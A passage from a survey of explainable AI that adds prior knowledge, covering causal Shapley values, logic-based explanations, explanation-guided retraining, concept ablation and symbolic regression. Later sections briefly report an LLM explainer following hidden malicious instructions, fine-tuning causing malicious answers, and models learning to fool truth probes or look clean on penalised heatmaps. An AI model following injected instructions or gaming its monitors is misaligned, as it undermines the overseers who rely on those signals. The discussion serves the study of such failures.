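*Causal Shapley Values* (Heskes, Claassen and colleagues, 2020) uses the causal knowledge differently. It keeps every order of the features but works out what would happen if someone intervened in the real world to set a feature to its value. Setting X₁ affects X₂ if X₁ causes X₂, as turning on a switch lights a lamp, but not if X₂ causes X₁. This table gives the credits for X₁ and X₂ under three causal structures, with the same data and model each time.

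| Method | X₁ causes X₂ | X₂ causes X₁ | Something else causes both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changing inputs separately | 0, 0.5 | 0, 0.5 | 0, 0.5 |
| Conditional | 0.25, 0.25 | 0.25, 0.25 | 0.25, 0.25 |
| Causal ordering | 0.5, 0 | 0, 0.5 | 0.25, 0.25 |
| Causal Shapley values | 0.25, 0.25 | 0, 0.5 | 0, 0.5 |

The last column shows the main advantage of causal Shapley values. Heskes and colleagues give the example of a genetic predisposition that causes both obesity and sleep apnoea. If obesity doesn't cause apnoea, and a model predicts hours of sleep from apnoea alone, obesity should get no credit. Causal ordering still gives it some, because neither feature comes before the other.

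The term "interventional" is confusing here. Many papers use it for the separate method because that method intervenes on the model's inputs, but causal Shapley values involve interventions in the world that the inputs describe.

### Faithful to what?

Researchers disagree about which method to use by default. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), Janzing and colleagues recommend changing inputs separately in almost all cases, because conditional values confuse association with causation. Aas and colleagues object that changing inputs separately runs the model on combinations that never occur. In Frye and colleagues' census data, for example, it could pair "never married" with "husband".

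The lamp example partly supports both sides. Whenever the switch and the lamp agree, a model that uses the lamp gives the same output as one that uses the switch. Only an impossible input, such as a lit lamp with the switch off, can distinguish the two models. The separate method therefore identifies the right input only because it uses unrealistic data.

*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) concludes that the choice should depend on the purpose. *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value* (2023) partly disagrees and argues that conditional values are true to both the model and the data, although it prefers the separate method for an example set in court. Conditional values do not seem true to the model in the lamp example, because they give the switch input half the credit even though deleting it would not change any prediction.

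The causal methods face the same objection, since causal ordering gives the switch all the credit. Heskes and colleagues partly address this by splitting each score into a direct and an indirect part. Their method gives the switch and the lamp 0.25 each, but the switch's share is entirely indirect and the lamp's is entirely direct. A reader who sees both parts can tell that the model doesn't use the switch.

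Ignoring causes can mislead people too. Heskes and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts bicycle rentals from temperature. Changing the inputs separately gives the same explanation for an autumn day and a winter day that are both 13°C. But 13°C is warm for winter and cool for autumn, and most people would mention that when explaining the number of rentals.

An attribution also depends heavily on whether the causal assumptions are right. In another of Heskes and colleagues' examples, a model outputs 1 if exactly one of two unrelated inputs is 1. When the output is 1, each input gets a credit of 0.25. With the same model and data, declaring that the first input comes before the second changes the credits under causal ordering to 0 and 0.5, even if the first has no effect on the second. Causal Shapley values stay at 0.25 each, so they are safer when people aren't sure that a causal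 link exists.

The order matters only if the method accounts for how features are related. *How important are the genes to explain the outcome* (2026) notes that ordinary and asymmetric values are identical when the method treats features as independent. The *shapr* software (2025) can calculate both asymmetric and causal values. The user groups the features and puts the groups in causal order. For causal values, the user must also state whether hidden common causes affect each group, which is often the hardest thing to know.

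### Explanations that follow by logic

A logical explanation lists enough facts about a person to guarantee the model's prediction. *REASONX* (State, Ruggieri and Turini, 2026) describes a common type, a set of feature values that fixes the prediction whatever the other values are and includes no value that the guarantee doesn't need.

Prior knowledge can make these explanations shorter. Suppose a model approves anyone who is an adult and owns a home. For an adult homeowner, the explanation needs both facts, because the model would refuse a child who owned a home. If the law allows only adults to own homes, no such child exists, so "owns a home" is enough to explain the approval.

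The shorter explanation is correct for all possible applicants, but it omits a condition that the model checks. If a clerk types a homeowner's age as 4 instead of 40, the model will refuse the loan and the guarantee will fail. The full explanation would have pointed to the error. A customer may prefer the shorter explanation, but someone debugging the model needs the full one.

REASONX, a tool by State and colleagues, lets users ask for explanations that satisfy conditions they choose. It works on decision trees, where each path is a set of inequalities, such as "income is at least £20,000 and age is below 60". Users write their knowledge as inequalities too, and the software finds the values that satisfy both sets.

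The imaginary loan model is a tree with a single split, at income ≥ age − 10 (with income in thousands). The 45-year-old could ask which applicants the model would approve, given that age must be at least 45. The answer would be:

income ≥ age − 10 and age ≥ 45

An ordinary counterfactual gives a single point, such as "earn £35,000". The inequalities also show that the applicant will need £36,000 at 46, which matters if a raise takes a year. The applicant could then add that their income can't exceed £34,000, and the software would report that no solution exists. Because each answer is a set of inequalities, users can build the next question on it.

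Users can also leave out a fact, such as income, and find out which incomes lead to approval for someone of a given age. Of the 17 explanation tools that State and colleagues compare, only theirs accepts such incomplete descriptions. Their tool can also relate explanations from two models, for example before and after retraining. The knowledge has to consist of linear inequalities, so users can state that rent is at most a third of income, but they can't state a rule that multiplies two unknown quantities.

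To explain a neural network, REASONX needs a decision tree trained to imitate it. REASONX's answers are exact for the tree, but State and colleagues note that they apply to the network only as far as the tree imitates it well. The bank can check a single suggestion by running the network on it, but a whole range of suggestions is harder to check.

### Ontologies in surrogate models

Since surrogate trees are approximations, researchers have some freedom to choose trees that people will understand. In 1995, Craven and Shavlik introduced Trepan, which trains a decision tree to imitate a neural network. The tree's branches can use conditions of the form "at least M of these N facts are true", like the rules that Towell and Shavlik extracted from their DNA networks.

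*Trepan Reloaded* (2020), by Confalonieri, Weyde and colleagues, added an ontology. The algorithm selects each question for the tree based on how well a feature separates the network's predictions, as usual, but also favours features that correspond to more general concepts. A general concept such as "heart disease" would therefore have an advantage over a rare subtype.

In a user study, researchers measured how accurately and quickly people answered questions using trees about finance and medicine, and asked how confident they were and how understandable they found the trees. The trees built with ontologies were easier to understand. This is better evidence of understandability than a count of branches, but it doesn't show how closely the tree matches the network. If the algorithm picks a familiar feature that separates the network's predictions less well, people may understand the tree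 clearly even though it imitates the network poorly. A team should therefore report how often the tree and the network agree, with and without the ontology.

Doctor XAI, by Panigutti, Perotti and Pedreschi (2020), explains a single prediction that a model makes about a patient from the diagnosis codes of their past visits. Like LIME, it trains a surrogate on the model's outputs for similar inputs. Random changes to a list of codes can produce medically implausible records, so Doctor XAI uses an ontology to choose the surrogate's training examples.

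Doctor XAI first uses the ontology to find real patients with related diagnoses, so two people with different types of heart failure count as similar even if they share no codes. It then creates more examples by removing related codes together, because a patient's record may contain several codes for the same problem. If the method removed only one heart failure code, the model could still recognise the condition from the others, and the explanation might wrongly suggest that heart failure didn't matter. Finally, it fits a decision tree to the model's predictions for all these patients and extracts a rule from the tree.

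The ontology affects only which patients the method considers. The real model makes the predictions for them, so each example shows how the model actually behaves, as with constrained counterfactuals. The tree that summarises these examples can still be wrong, and choosing different neighbours might produce a different rule.

### When knowledge makes an explanation look right

The central objection is strongest for explanations of image models. To find out what a network associates with a class such as "dog", researchers can start with an arbitrary image and adjust its pixels to maximise the network's score for that class. Beckh and colleagues report that this usually produces a meaningless mosaic of fine detail. Researchers therefore add what they know about natural images by penalising abrupt differences between neighbouring pixels or blurring the image slightly at each step, and recognisable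 shapes appear.

These pictures are more pleasant to look at, but the mosaic really did produce a confident prediction. Someone who sees only the smooth picture may assume that the network relies on the same features as people do. The smooth picture shows that the network responds to dog-like shapes, but not that a confident prediction requires them.

Because of this risk, Beckh and colleagues call for standard tests to ensure that explanations don't become less faithful as they become more plausible, and note that no such tests exist yet.

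The risk is smaller when the knowledge only limits which inputs a method considers, because anyone can check the result by running the model. The main danger is then what the explanation omits. If the knowledge changes how the method divides credit among the inputs, as causal ordering does, running the model again can't settle whether the credits are right, because they partly describe the world rather than the model. A team can at least produce the explanation with and without the knowledge and show readers where the two differ.

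### Explanations that a language model writes

Some explanation systems use a language model to put their results into words. Bayer, Lohr and colleagues (2026), in *Using Large Language Models and Knowledge Graphs to Improve the Interpretability*, built one for a factory robot that places screws in holes at various angles. Several models predict whether the robot will succeed. A knowledge graph links these models to their tasks, training data and equipment, and to explanations such as Shapley values.

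When someone asks a question, the language model (the older GPT-4o) first picks the relevant type of entry in the graph, such as "dataset". It then picks a particular entry and keeps requesting connected entries until it has enough information or finds nothing new. For example, it can follow links from a dataset to the models trained on it, and from those models to the task they perform. Finally, it writes an answer.

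Twenty people with professional experience in AI rated the answers on five-point scales, some as answers for developers and others as answers for factory workers. The scores were middling to high, but varied more for the answers meant for workers. Some participants found unexplained technical terms confusing and wanted a short summary before the details.

The researchers had already checked that the answers were correct, so the ratings concern only the presentation. The study didn't compare the system with one that had no graph, so it can't show how much the graph helped. The system is also only as faithful as the explanations in the graph. If a Shapley value is misleading about a model, describing it clearly will mislead more people.

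The researchers also tried 24 difficult questions. When they asked "What task is easier?", the system answered that picking up screws was easier than placing them, partly because the graph listed no models for picking them up. This answer is plausible and cites the graph, but the graph contains no evidence about difficulty, and the missing models might only mean that nobody had built one yet. The system should have asked what "easier" meant. It also offered to do things it couldn't do, and it sometimes followed malicious instructions hidden in a question. It was more reliable on narrow questions that the graph could answer.

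### Letting people ask for more

Developers can't always know in advance what a user understands or can change. An interactive explanation lets the user supply this knowledge during the conversation. For example, a loan applicant who is told "move to a cheaper area" can reply that they have to stay near their parents, and the system can look for another option.

Beckh and colleagues describe several such systems. Krause and colleagues' tool shows which features matter to a prediction and lets users change the values of those features to see what happens. MUSE describes how the model behaves for groups of people defined by features the user chooses. Glass-Box answers spoken questions through a virtual assistant.

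People who used MUSE seemed to understand the model's logic better and more quickly, and people who used Krause and colleagues' tool improved their models. These systems also avoid some of the problems with fixed constraints, because a user can remove a restriction and see what it was hiding.

But users who explore only the features they already consider important may never discover that the model relies on another one. An interactive system should therefore start with an unrestricted explanation, or at least warn users when a feature they left out has a large effect.

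In a study by Sokol and Flach, users were generally satisfied with interactive explanations but complained that they couldn't challenge the explanations. A customer could ask why the model had refused a loan and what would change the decision, but objecting to a bad reason had no effect on the model.

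## Turning explanations into knowledge that corrects the model

The classifier that recognised horses by a photographer's watermark looked excellent until researchers examined its explanations. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) compared this classifier, which used an older technique called Fisher vectors, with a neural network that also did very well on test pictures. For a picture of a horse, the network's heatmap highlighted the horse and rider, while the Fisher vector classifier's heatmap highlighted the watermark in the lower left corner.

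About a fifth of the horse pictures had such a watermark. (Beckh and colleagues, summarizing the case, say most did.) The test pictures came from the same collection, so the watermark was just as useful there, and the accuracy score did not reveal the problem. Two experiments confirmed what the heatmap suggested. Cutting the watermark out of horse pictures greatly reduced the classifier's confidence that they showed horses, but hardly affected the network. Pasting it onto a picture of a Ferrari changed the classifier's answer from "car" to "horse".

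The pictures came from a well-known competition. According to *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019), neither the organisers nor the participants noticed the watermarks for years. Researchers call a model with this kind of fault a Clever Hans predictor, after a horse that people around 1900 believed could count.

Inspecting heatmaps for thousands of pictures is tedious, so Lapuschkin and colleagues wrote software that groups similar ones. With it, they found four ways in which the older classifier recognised horses: by the horse and rider, by hurdles and other riding equipment, by the watermark in upright pictures, and by the watermark in wide pictures. They also found a fault in the neural network, which recognised some aeroplanes by the plain blue border that the researchers had added to make the pictures square. People had missed this when they inspected heatmaps for all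 20 types of object.

To fix such a fault, someone has to state it in a form that training can use. *A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior* (Friedrich, Stammer and colleagues, 2022) describes the process as a loop. The developers select examples, the model makes predictions, and an explanation method explains them. A person corrects the explanations, usually by marking parts of the picture that should not matter, and the developers retrain the model. They repeat this until the model is good enough or they run out of time. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) sorts repairs by whether they change the data, the model or only how people use the finished model. Here too, Beckh and colleagues found that most methods add a term to the loss and very few change the architecture.

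### Penalising a wrong reason

Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, proposed the best-known loss of this kind:

loss = label loss + λ₁ Σₙ Σ_d [A_nd × ∂/∂x_nd (Σₖ log ŷ_nk)]² + λ₂ Σᵢ θᵢ²

The mask A is 1 where an expert says that feature d should not matter in example n, and 0 elsewhere. ŷ_nk is the predicted probability of class k, and the derivative, called the input gradient, measures how quickly the logarithms of these probabilities change with the feature. The last term is an ordinary penalty on large weights θ.

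Take a model with two inputs. Let x₁ be 1 if a picture contains the outline of a horse and x₂ be 1 if it has a watermark. The model multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results and converts the total to a probability that the picture shows a horse. If every horse in the training data has a watermark, then x₁ = x₂ = 1 for all of them, and these two models make the same predictions for horses:

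| Weights (outline, watermark) | Probability with both | Probability without the watermark | Penalty if the expert masks x₂ | Sum of squared weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 0.88 | 0.73 | 0.58 | 2 |
| 2, 0 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0 | 4 |

With two classes and a predicted probability p, the gradient for the watermark is (1 − 2p) × w₂. For the first model this is (1 − 2 × 0.88) × 1 = −0.76, and its square is 0.58. Only the expert's mask favours the second model. The label loss is 0.13 for both models, and the ordinary penalty on large weights favours the model that uses the watermark, because using two inputs keeps both weights small.

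With the same formula, the penalty can fall even when the model relies more on the watermark. Suppose training reduces the outline's weight in the first model from 1 to 0. The model now relies entirely on the watermark, but its penalty falls from 0.58 to 0.21 because it has become less certain. The label loss rises from 0.13 to 0.31, which outweighs the lower penalty if λ₁ is 0.2 but not if λ₁ is 1. Weights of (2, 0) would still be better than either, but training moves in small steps and may not reach them.

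Ross and colleagues recommend choosing λ₁ so that the label loss and the explanation penalty start at a similar size. They found that a much larger λ₁ left the model no better than random guessing. Developers can't choose λ₁ by its accuracy on held-out data, because those data usually contain the same watermark.

In their main test, Ross and colleagues added a small grey square to a corner of each picture of a handwritten digit. The square's shade indicated the digit in the training pictures but was random in the test pictures. An ordinary network got 99.6% of the training pictures right but only 55% of the test pictures. With the squares masked, its test accuracy rose to about 96%, the same as that of a network trained on pictures without squares.

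The expert doesn't have to mask every picture. On an artificial dataset where either of two rules gave the right answer, masking about 5% of the examples made the network switch rules. Masking fifty examples, or 0.2%, was enough when every training step included some of them.

Ross and colleagues also suggest a method for cases where nobody knows which reason is wrong. Developers train one model, find the inputs with the largest gradients, and train a second model with those inputs masked. They can repeat this until accuracy drops, then ask an expert which model has the most sensible reasons. On the digits with grey squares, the second model avoided the squares without human help.

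### Changing the pictures instead

Software can also use a correction to create counterexamples. If an expert marks the watermark as irrelevant, it can make copies of the picture with random pixels in that area and keep the label "horse". The watermark then no longer helps to identify those pictures. This works with any model, including those without gradients to penalise.

In Friedrich and colleagues' comparison on digits with added squares, however, counterexamples needed considerably more masked pictures to overcome the squares than Ross and colleagues' gradient penalty, which needed only a few dozen. Counterexamples also depend on complete masks. They raised accuracy by 20 percentage points when the masks covered the whole square but by only 7 when the masks covered part of it, because the copies still contained the rest. The gradient penalty raised accuracy by about 20 points in both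 cases.

In *Interpretations are Useful*, Rieger, Singh and colleagues (2019) trained a network on 21,654 pictures of skin lesions, of which 2,282 showed cancer. About half of the harmless lesions had a colourful patch next to them, but none of the cancers did. The network learned to treat a patch as a sign that a lesion was harmless, which would be dangerous for a cancer patient with a patch.

Rieger and colleagues penalised a different kind of explanation. Their method follows a group of pixels through the network and splits each output into the part that comes from those pixels and the part from everything else. If the score for "harmless" is 5, for instance, the patch might contribute 3 and the rest of the picture 2. Training then pushes the 3 towards zero. Software found the patches by looking for areas whose colour differed from typical white skin, so nobody had to draw masks by hand.

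The table shows results for test pictures without patches. The F1 score combines the share of cancers that the model finds with the share of its cancer predictions that are correct. A perfect score is 1.

| Training method | AUC | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training on all pictures | 0.87 | 0.56 |
| Ordinary training without the patch pictures | 0.88 | 0.59 |
| Ross and colleagues' gradient penalty | 0.75 | 0.46 |
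| Rieger and colleagues' penalty | 0.89 | 0.61 |

Their penalty did best, but deleting the pictures with patches achieved at least half of the improvement. Deletion needs no explanation method once someone knows about the patches. The gradient penalty did badly, although memory limits prevented the researchers from tuning it fully. *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors* (2019) points out that Rieger and colleagues' method needs special rules for every type of layer, which may rule out some architectures.

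Friedrich and colleagues tried six correction methods on a similar set of skin images, and none improved accuracy. But accuracy is a crude measure for this task, because a model that labeled every lesion in Rieger and colleagues' data harmless would be right 89% of the time.

The skin pictures also show why developers may have to correct a model more than once. After Friedrich and colleagues penalised the network for using the patches, heatmaps showed that it was using another irrelevant feature, the dark corners of some pictures.

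### The irrelevant-cue experiment

When an expert's correction improves a model, the improvement may not come from what the expert said. *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA* (Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan, 2020) tested this on models that answer questions about pictures. Such models often guess from the wording of the question. If most training questions that begin "What sport" have the answer "tennis", a model can do well without using the picture. The tests used VQA-CP, a dataset in which the common answers differ between training and testing, so these guesses fail.

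Two earlier methods, HINT and SCR, used information from people about which parts of a picture mattered. They trained the model to be most sensitive to those parts, and accuracy rose by 8 to 10 points. Shrestha and colleagues repeated the training with useless cues. In one version they reversed the importance scores, so the model learned to look at the irrelevant parts. In others they used random scores, in one case drawing new ones on every pass through the data.

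| Cues used in training | HINT, test accuracy (%) | SCR, test accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary model) | 40.1 | 40.1 |
| From people | 48.2 | 49.1 |
| Reversed | 48.0 | 49.2 |
| Random, fixed | 48.1 | 49.1 |
| Random, changing | 48.1 | 49.2 |

This is a randomised-knowledge control, like the scrambled gene pathways, and the methods failed it. The differences between the kinds of cue were not statistically significant, and models trained with different cues mostly got the same questions right and wrong.

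Shrestha and colleagues concluded that the extra penalty worked as a regulariser. It made the training data harder to fit, so the model partly forgot which answers usually went with which questions. With human cues, HINT's accuracy on the training questions fell from 84.0% to 73.9%. HINT also reduced test accuracy from 64.4% to 61.3% on a dataset where forgetting the common answers is a disadvantage because they stay the same between training and testing.

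To test this explanation, they replaced the cues with a penalty that pushes the score of every answer towards zero, even the right one. With the penalty applied to just 1% of the training data, the model scored 48.9%, about the same as with the methods that used human knowledge.

The region that most influenced a correct answer was relevant more often with the human cues than with the useless ones. But even with the human cues, it was relevant for only 30% of HINT's correct answers and 20% of SCR's.

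### Do better corrections pass the test?

In response, *VisFIS* (Ying, Hase and Bansal, 2022) uses the same kind of human cues in four ways. It trains the model to answer correctly from the important parts of a picture alone, to give low-confidence answers when it sees only the unimportant parts, to ignore changes in the unimportant parts, and to give explanations that match the human ones. The table shows accuracy on three datasets, where the common answers again differ between training and testing.

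| Dataset | Ordinary model (%) | VisFIS, human cues (%) | VisFIS, random cues (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLEVR-XAI (computer-generated scenes) | 36.8 | 43.8 | 33.3 |
| GQA (photographs) | 31.8 | 34.9 | 29.9 |
| VQA-HAT (photographs) | 28.8 | 31.2 | 27.5 |

The model did worse with random cues than with no cues, so what the people had marked mattered. In the same tests, HINT and SCR did little or no better than the ordinary model, which fits Shrestha and colleagues' result.

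VisFIS may not work by making the model's explanations more like human ones. On the computer-generated scenes, its explanations agreed with the human cues less than the ordinary model's did (a correlation of about 0.23 versus 0.29). Ying and colleagues argue that agreement matters only when the explanation is faithful. They grouped four million predictions by how well the explanation passed tests of faithfulness. Among the most faithful explanations, predictions were right about 90% of the time when the explanation matched the human cues closely and about 12.5% of the time when it hardly matched them. Among the least faithful, how well the explanation matched the human cues was almost unrelated to whether the prediction was right.

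Reich and Schultz (2024), in *Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA*, found a different problem with the earlier experiments. The models receive a list of objects that other software has detected in the picture, not the picture itself. If that software misses a cow, no human cue can teach the model to use the cow. Only 30% of the training questions came with all the objects needed to answer them. The usual way of turning human cues into object scores also relies on position alone, so more than half of the objects it marked as relevant were merely close to a relevant one.

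Reich and Schultz added the missing objects to the training data and checked that each marked object was the right one. They then tested the models on questions whose relevant objects the software had detected correctly. On these questions, VisFIS raised accuracy by 1.7 points with the original data (from 55.9% to 57.6%) and by 6.3 points with the repaired data (from 62.5% to 68.8%). When they repaired the objects but still matched the cues by position, VisFIS reached only 66.4%. More precise cues therefore helped more, which is hard to explain if the cues only act as a regulariser. HINT gained 1.6 points even with the repaired data.

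Friedrich and colleagues ran the same sort of control on the digits with grey squares, giving each method either correct masks or arbitrary ones. An ordinary network got 78.9% of the test pictures right. The table shows the change in accuracy in percentage points.

| Method | Correct masks | Arbitrary masks |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient penalty (Ross and colleagues) | +19.9 | +3.3 |
| Decomposition penalty (Rieger and colleagues) | +18.2 | +17.8 |
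| HINT | +17.7 | +4.1 |
| Counterexamples | +20.0 | +0.3 |

Counterexamples and the gradient penalty clearly relied on the content of the masks. The decomposition penalty worked almost as well with arbitrary masks, so its success on the skin pictures may be partly due to regularisation. HINT passed this test, although it failed on questions about pictures. A team therefore can't rely on a method's results on other tasks and should repeat its own training with meaningless corrections.

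### Saying what is right

Most of these methods penalize a model for using the wrong features. Tao and Shokri (2025), in *Machine Learning from Explanations*, argue that this does not teach the model to use the right ones. A horse classifier that can no longer use the watermark may use the grass or the fence instead. People would have to list every possible mistake in advance, when they could instead point to the horse once. Tao and Shokri add that if people already know a feature is misleading, they would do better to remove it from the data.

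Friedrich and colleagues think that wrong reasons are usually easier to identify. The two views suit different cases. Anyone can see that a watermark is irrelevant, but even a specialist may struggle to outline exactly what makes a skin lesion cancerous. But the right reason is easy to state for two nearly identical blue birds in Tao and Shokri's tests, because one species has a larger beak.

Tao and Shokri also point out that adding an explanation term to the loss can fail when the label term and the explanation term require opposite changes to the weights. The changes then partly cancel out, and the model learns slowly or gets stuck.

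The alternative method repeats two steps. First, the network trains on the labels as usual. Then it processes a copy of the picture with everything blank except the important region, and a small extra layer learns to make the full picture's features resemble the copy's. Only that layer changes in the second step, so the rest of the network doesn't receive conflicting updates.

To check that the networks had learned the intended rule, the researchers tested them on new kinds of pictures. In one experiment, networks learned to tell foxes with triangular heads from cats with round heads in simple drawings. The researchers then tested whether the networks could classify triangles and circles without bodies.

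| Training drawings | Labels only (%) | Gradient penalty (%) | Two-step method (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 58.7 | 61.6 | 77.2 |
| 100 | 62.3 | 60.6 | 81.3 |
| 500 | 76.4 | 79.5 | 89.0 |
| 1,000 | 84.6 | 82.2 | 91.6 |

This is a better test than comparing heatmaps, because a network that used some other feature of the drawings would probably fail. The advantage was smaller with more data and disappeared with 1,000 drawings when only a tenth of them were foxes. The networks and pictures were also tiny. Tao and Shokri acknowledge that their method can't force a model to use only the right reasons.

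### Corrections for language models

People can't mark the important words in millions of documents, so researchers have looked for other sources of corrections. *Hybrid Attribution Priors for Explainable and Robust Model Training* (2025) uses a large language model to score the words in a text, then trains a small classifier to give similar weight to those words. For a request to check an alarm, ordinary attribution methods would highlight "alarm", which is just as common in requests to set one. Training on such scores could make the classifier worse at separating categories it already confuses. The method therefore shows the large model all the categories first, so that it gives higher scores to words like "check" that distinguish them. These scores still need checking, as do the priors that researchers ask language models for.

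Casademunt, Juang and colleagues (2025), in *Steering Out-of-Distribution Generalization with Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning*, correct a language model through its internal state. Fine-tuning, which means further training on a narrow task, can have unwanted side effects. For example, a model fine-tuned to write insecure computer code may start giving malicious answers to unrelated questions. The researchers look for directions in the model's internal state that correspond to unwanted concepts, in much the same way as concept activation vectors do. During fine-tuning, they remove those directions:

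h′ = h − (h · v)v

Here h is the internal state and v is a direction of length 1. If h is (3, 4) and v is (0, 1), the result is (3, 0). The model has to learn the task without using the unwanted concept, so strengthening that concept would not improve its performance during training. After training, the developers use the model without the restriction. In the insecure-code case, this reduced malicious answers about tenfold without making the model worse at the task it was trained on, and the researchers did not have to change the training data.

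The approach depends on people interpreting the directions correctly. If v also encodes useful information, the model can't use that information during fine-tuning either. If other directions also encode the concept, removing v removes only part of it.

Work from 2026 uses internal signals as a training goal. *Features as Rewards* (2026) uses probes to estimate from a model's internal features whether a claim is correct, and rewards a language model for writing claims that the probes rate as true. The probes take the place of human fact-checkers, who would give better feedback but would be far too slow to check every claim. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) uses interpretability both to examine the training data and to shape what a model learns.

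### When the explanation becomes the target

An explanation is useful for checking a model because the model was not trained to make its explanations look good. Once training rewards good-looking explanations, the model may learn to produce them while still relying on the wrong reason, and people can then no longer use the explanations to notice the problem.

This can happen even with the simple gradient penalty. Suppose the horse model contains a unit that switches sharply from 0 to 1 as the watermark's value passes 0.5:

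unit = 1 / (1 + e^(−20(x₂ − 0.5))), score = 4 × (unit − 0.5)

With a watermark, the score is about 2 and the probability of "horse" is 0.88. Without one, the probability is 0.12. The watermark determines the prediction, but the unit's output is almost flat at both x₂ = 0 and x₂ = 1, so a tiny change in x₂ has almost no effect. The penalty is below 0.00001, compared with 0.58 for the model with weights of (1, 1). Ross and colleagues recognise that input gradients can be close to zero for features that matter.

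Friedrich and colleagues measured the extent of this problem in practice. They penalised one kind of heatmap and then examined the model with three kinds. The figures show, in per cent, how strongly each heatmap highlighted the misleading area. Grad-CAM is a heatmap method that uses one of a network's later layers.

| Pictures | Heatmap penalised in training | Input gradients | Grad-CAM | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
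| Digits | None | 23.1 | 38.7 | 59.8 |
| Digits | Input gradients | 0.0 | 13.3 | 32.1 |
| Digits | Grad-CAM | 11.9 | 1.5 | 33.3 |
| Skin | None | 33.2 | 35.2 | 63.6 |
| Skin | Input gradients | 16.6 | 27.4 | 58.9 |
| Skin | Grad-CAM | 11.9 | 0.9 | 34.7 |

The penalised heatmap improved most in nearly every case, so it overstates the overall improvement. Someone who checked the skin model only with Grad-CAM would think the problem had vanished, although LIME still highlighted the patches quite strongly. But the other heatmaps improved too, so training had changed more than the explanation it targeted.

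It is also possible that LIME was wrong. The digit network trained with the gradient penalty got 98.8% of the test pictures right, the same as a network that had never seen a grey square, so it is very unlikely to have relied on the squares. Developers can test this directly by removing the square or pasting in a different one and checking how the network behaves, which is better evidence in this case than any heatmap.

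Such tests are harder to design for language models, because nobody can list every situation in which unwanted behavior might appear. Developers therefore want to keep probes and other internal signals for monitoring models, and some worry that training on these signals will make them unreliable. If a model is rewarded for claims that a truth probe rates as true, it might learn to write false claims that get the same rating.

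People who train models on such signals have several replies. *Features as Rewards* notes that its probes are extremely simple, which limits what they can end up rewarding. Developers can also run the unchanged probe on a separate copy of the original model, so training can't alter the features it reads. Concept ablation avoids part of the problem because it blocks a direction while the model learns and doesn't reward a clean-looking internal state. Researchers judge the result by the model's answers. But the model could still learn to represent the concept in another direction.

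This evidence doesn't show that training on explanations is always safe or always harmful, so it is sensible to keep at least one explanation method out of training and use it only for checking. If the explanations targeted in training improve but those from the reserved method don't, the correction has probably failed.

### Equations recovered from a network

Explanations can also give people new knowledge. The rules that Towell and Shavlik extracted from their DNA network were an early example. In physics, researchers have recovered equations. Cranmer, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2020), in *Discovering Symbolic Models from Deep Learning with Inductive Biases*, used graph networks, which treat objects such as planets as points joined by links. For each pair of objects, one part of the network computes a list of numbers called a message. Another part adds up the messages that reach an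 object and predicts how that object will move.

This design resembles Newtonian physics, in which an object's acceleration depends on the sum of the forces on it. The messages could therefore act as forces, but the network could also spread one force over dozens of numbers and reassemble it later. The researchers added a penalty that pushes most of the numbers in each message to zero. The few that remain are simple enough to study.

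The next step is symbolic regression, in which software searches many formulas for a short one that fits. Suppose one number in the message is 8 when two objects are 1 unit apart, 2 when they are 2 apart, and 0.5 when they are 4 apart. The formula 8/r², where r is the distance, fits all three. The r² describes how the force weakens with distance, but the 8 has no fixed meaning because the network could double every message and halve its effect later.

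On simulated systems, Cranmer and colleagues recovered the force laws they had used to create the data. They then applied the method to a simulation of dark matter and found a new formula that uses the masses of nearby structures to predict how concentrated the dark matter is. The formula worked better than the network on data unlike the training data; a short formula is less able to fit chance patterns in the training data.

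In *Rediscovering Orbital Mechanics with Machine Learning*, Lemos, Jeffrey and colleagues (2022) trained a graph network on 30 years of real, rather than simulated, movements of the Sun, the planets and large moons. Symbolic regression then produced Newton's law of gravitation, and the method also estimated the bodies' masses, which the researchers had not supplied. But they had built in Newton's second and third laws of motion and the assumption that physics is the same in every place and direction. Prior knowledge had already narrowed the search to forces between pairs of objects.

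This answer can be checked against the known law of gravitation, but there is no known law to check the dark matter formula against. That formula describes a simulation, and another short formula might fit the same messages almost as well. Like the cancer gene that P-NET highlighted, it needs independent evidence before it counts as validated knowledge. If the evidence supports it, researchers can build it into the next model as an equation.

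## Testing whether the knowledge made the model more interpretable

Beckh and colleagues found that papers on prior knowledge often did not evaluate their explanations, and that those that did shared no preferred measure. They therefore could not tell which kinds of knowledge, or which ways of adding it, help most.

Recent reviews of explainable AI report that the field has no agreed way to evaluate explanations. *Self-Explainability in Self-Adaptive and Self-Organising Systems* (2026) concluded that, without a unified standard, researchers choose whatever measure seems sensible for their own case. *Evaluating Explainability* (2025) reports that medical AI lacks a comprehensive framework and proposes one based on consistency, plausibility, faithfulness and usefulness. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) argues that researchers can't solve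 the problem with a dataset of correct explanations, because whether an explanation works depends on who reads it and in what context.

Tests with people are rare. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, searched a database and found 18,254 papers on explainable AI. Only 253 had titles or abstracts that mentioned some kind of test with people, and 128 of those, or 0.7% of the total, had run one. The true share is probably higher, because the search missed papers that described a user study only in the main text. An earlier survey by Nauta and colleagues of 300 papers from leading conferences found that one in five had tested with users.

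Many of the 128 tests were also weak. Thirteen papers did not report how many people took part. Many simply asked people whether the method was explainable, or compared it with an obviously bad alternative. Some of the papers without a test argued that they didn't need one because their model was explainable by design, and anyone who has built readable knowledge into a model may be tempted to argue the same.

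### What each measure can miss

Researchers commonly use six kinds of measure, and a model can do well on any of them without being easier to understand.

| Measure | Good result | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Removal test | The prediction depends on the inputs that the explanation cites | Other inputs that carry the same information |
| Agreement with experts | The explanation cites what an expert would cite | Whether the model used it |
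| User prediction | People can predict the model's output in new cases | Whether they would study the explanation in normal use |
| Explanation size | The explanation has few words, rules or features | What it leaves out |
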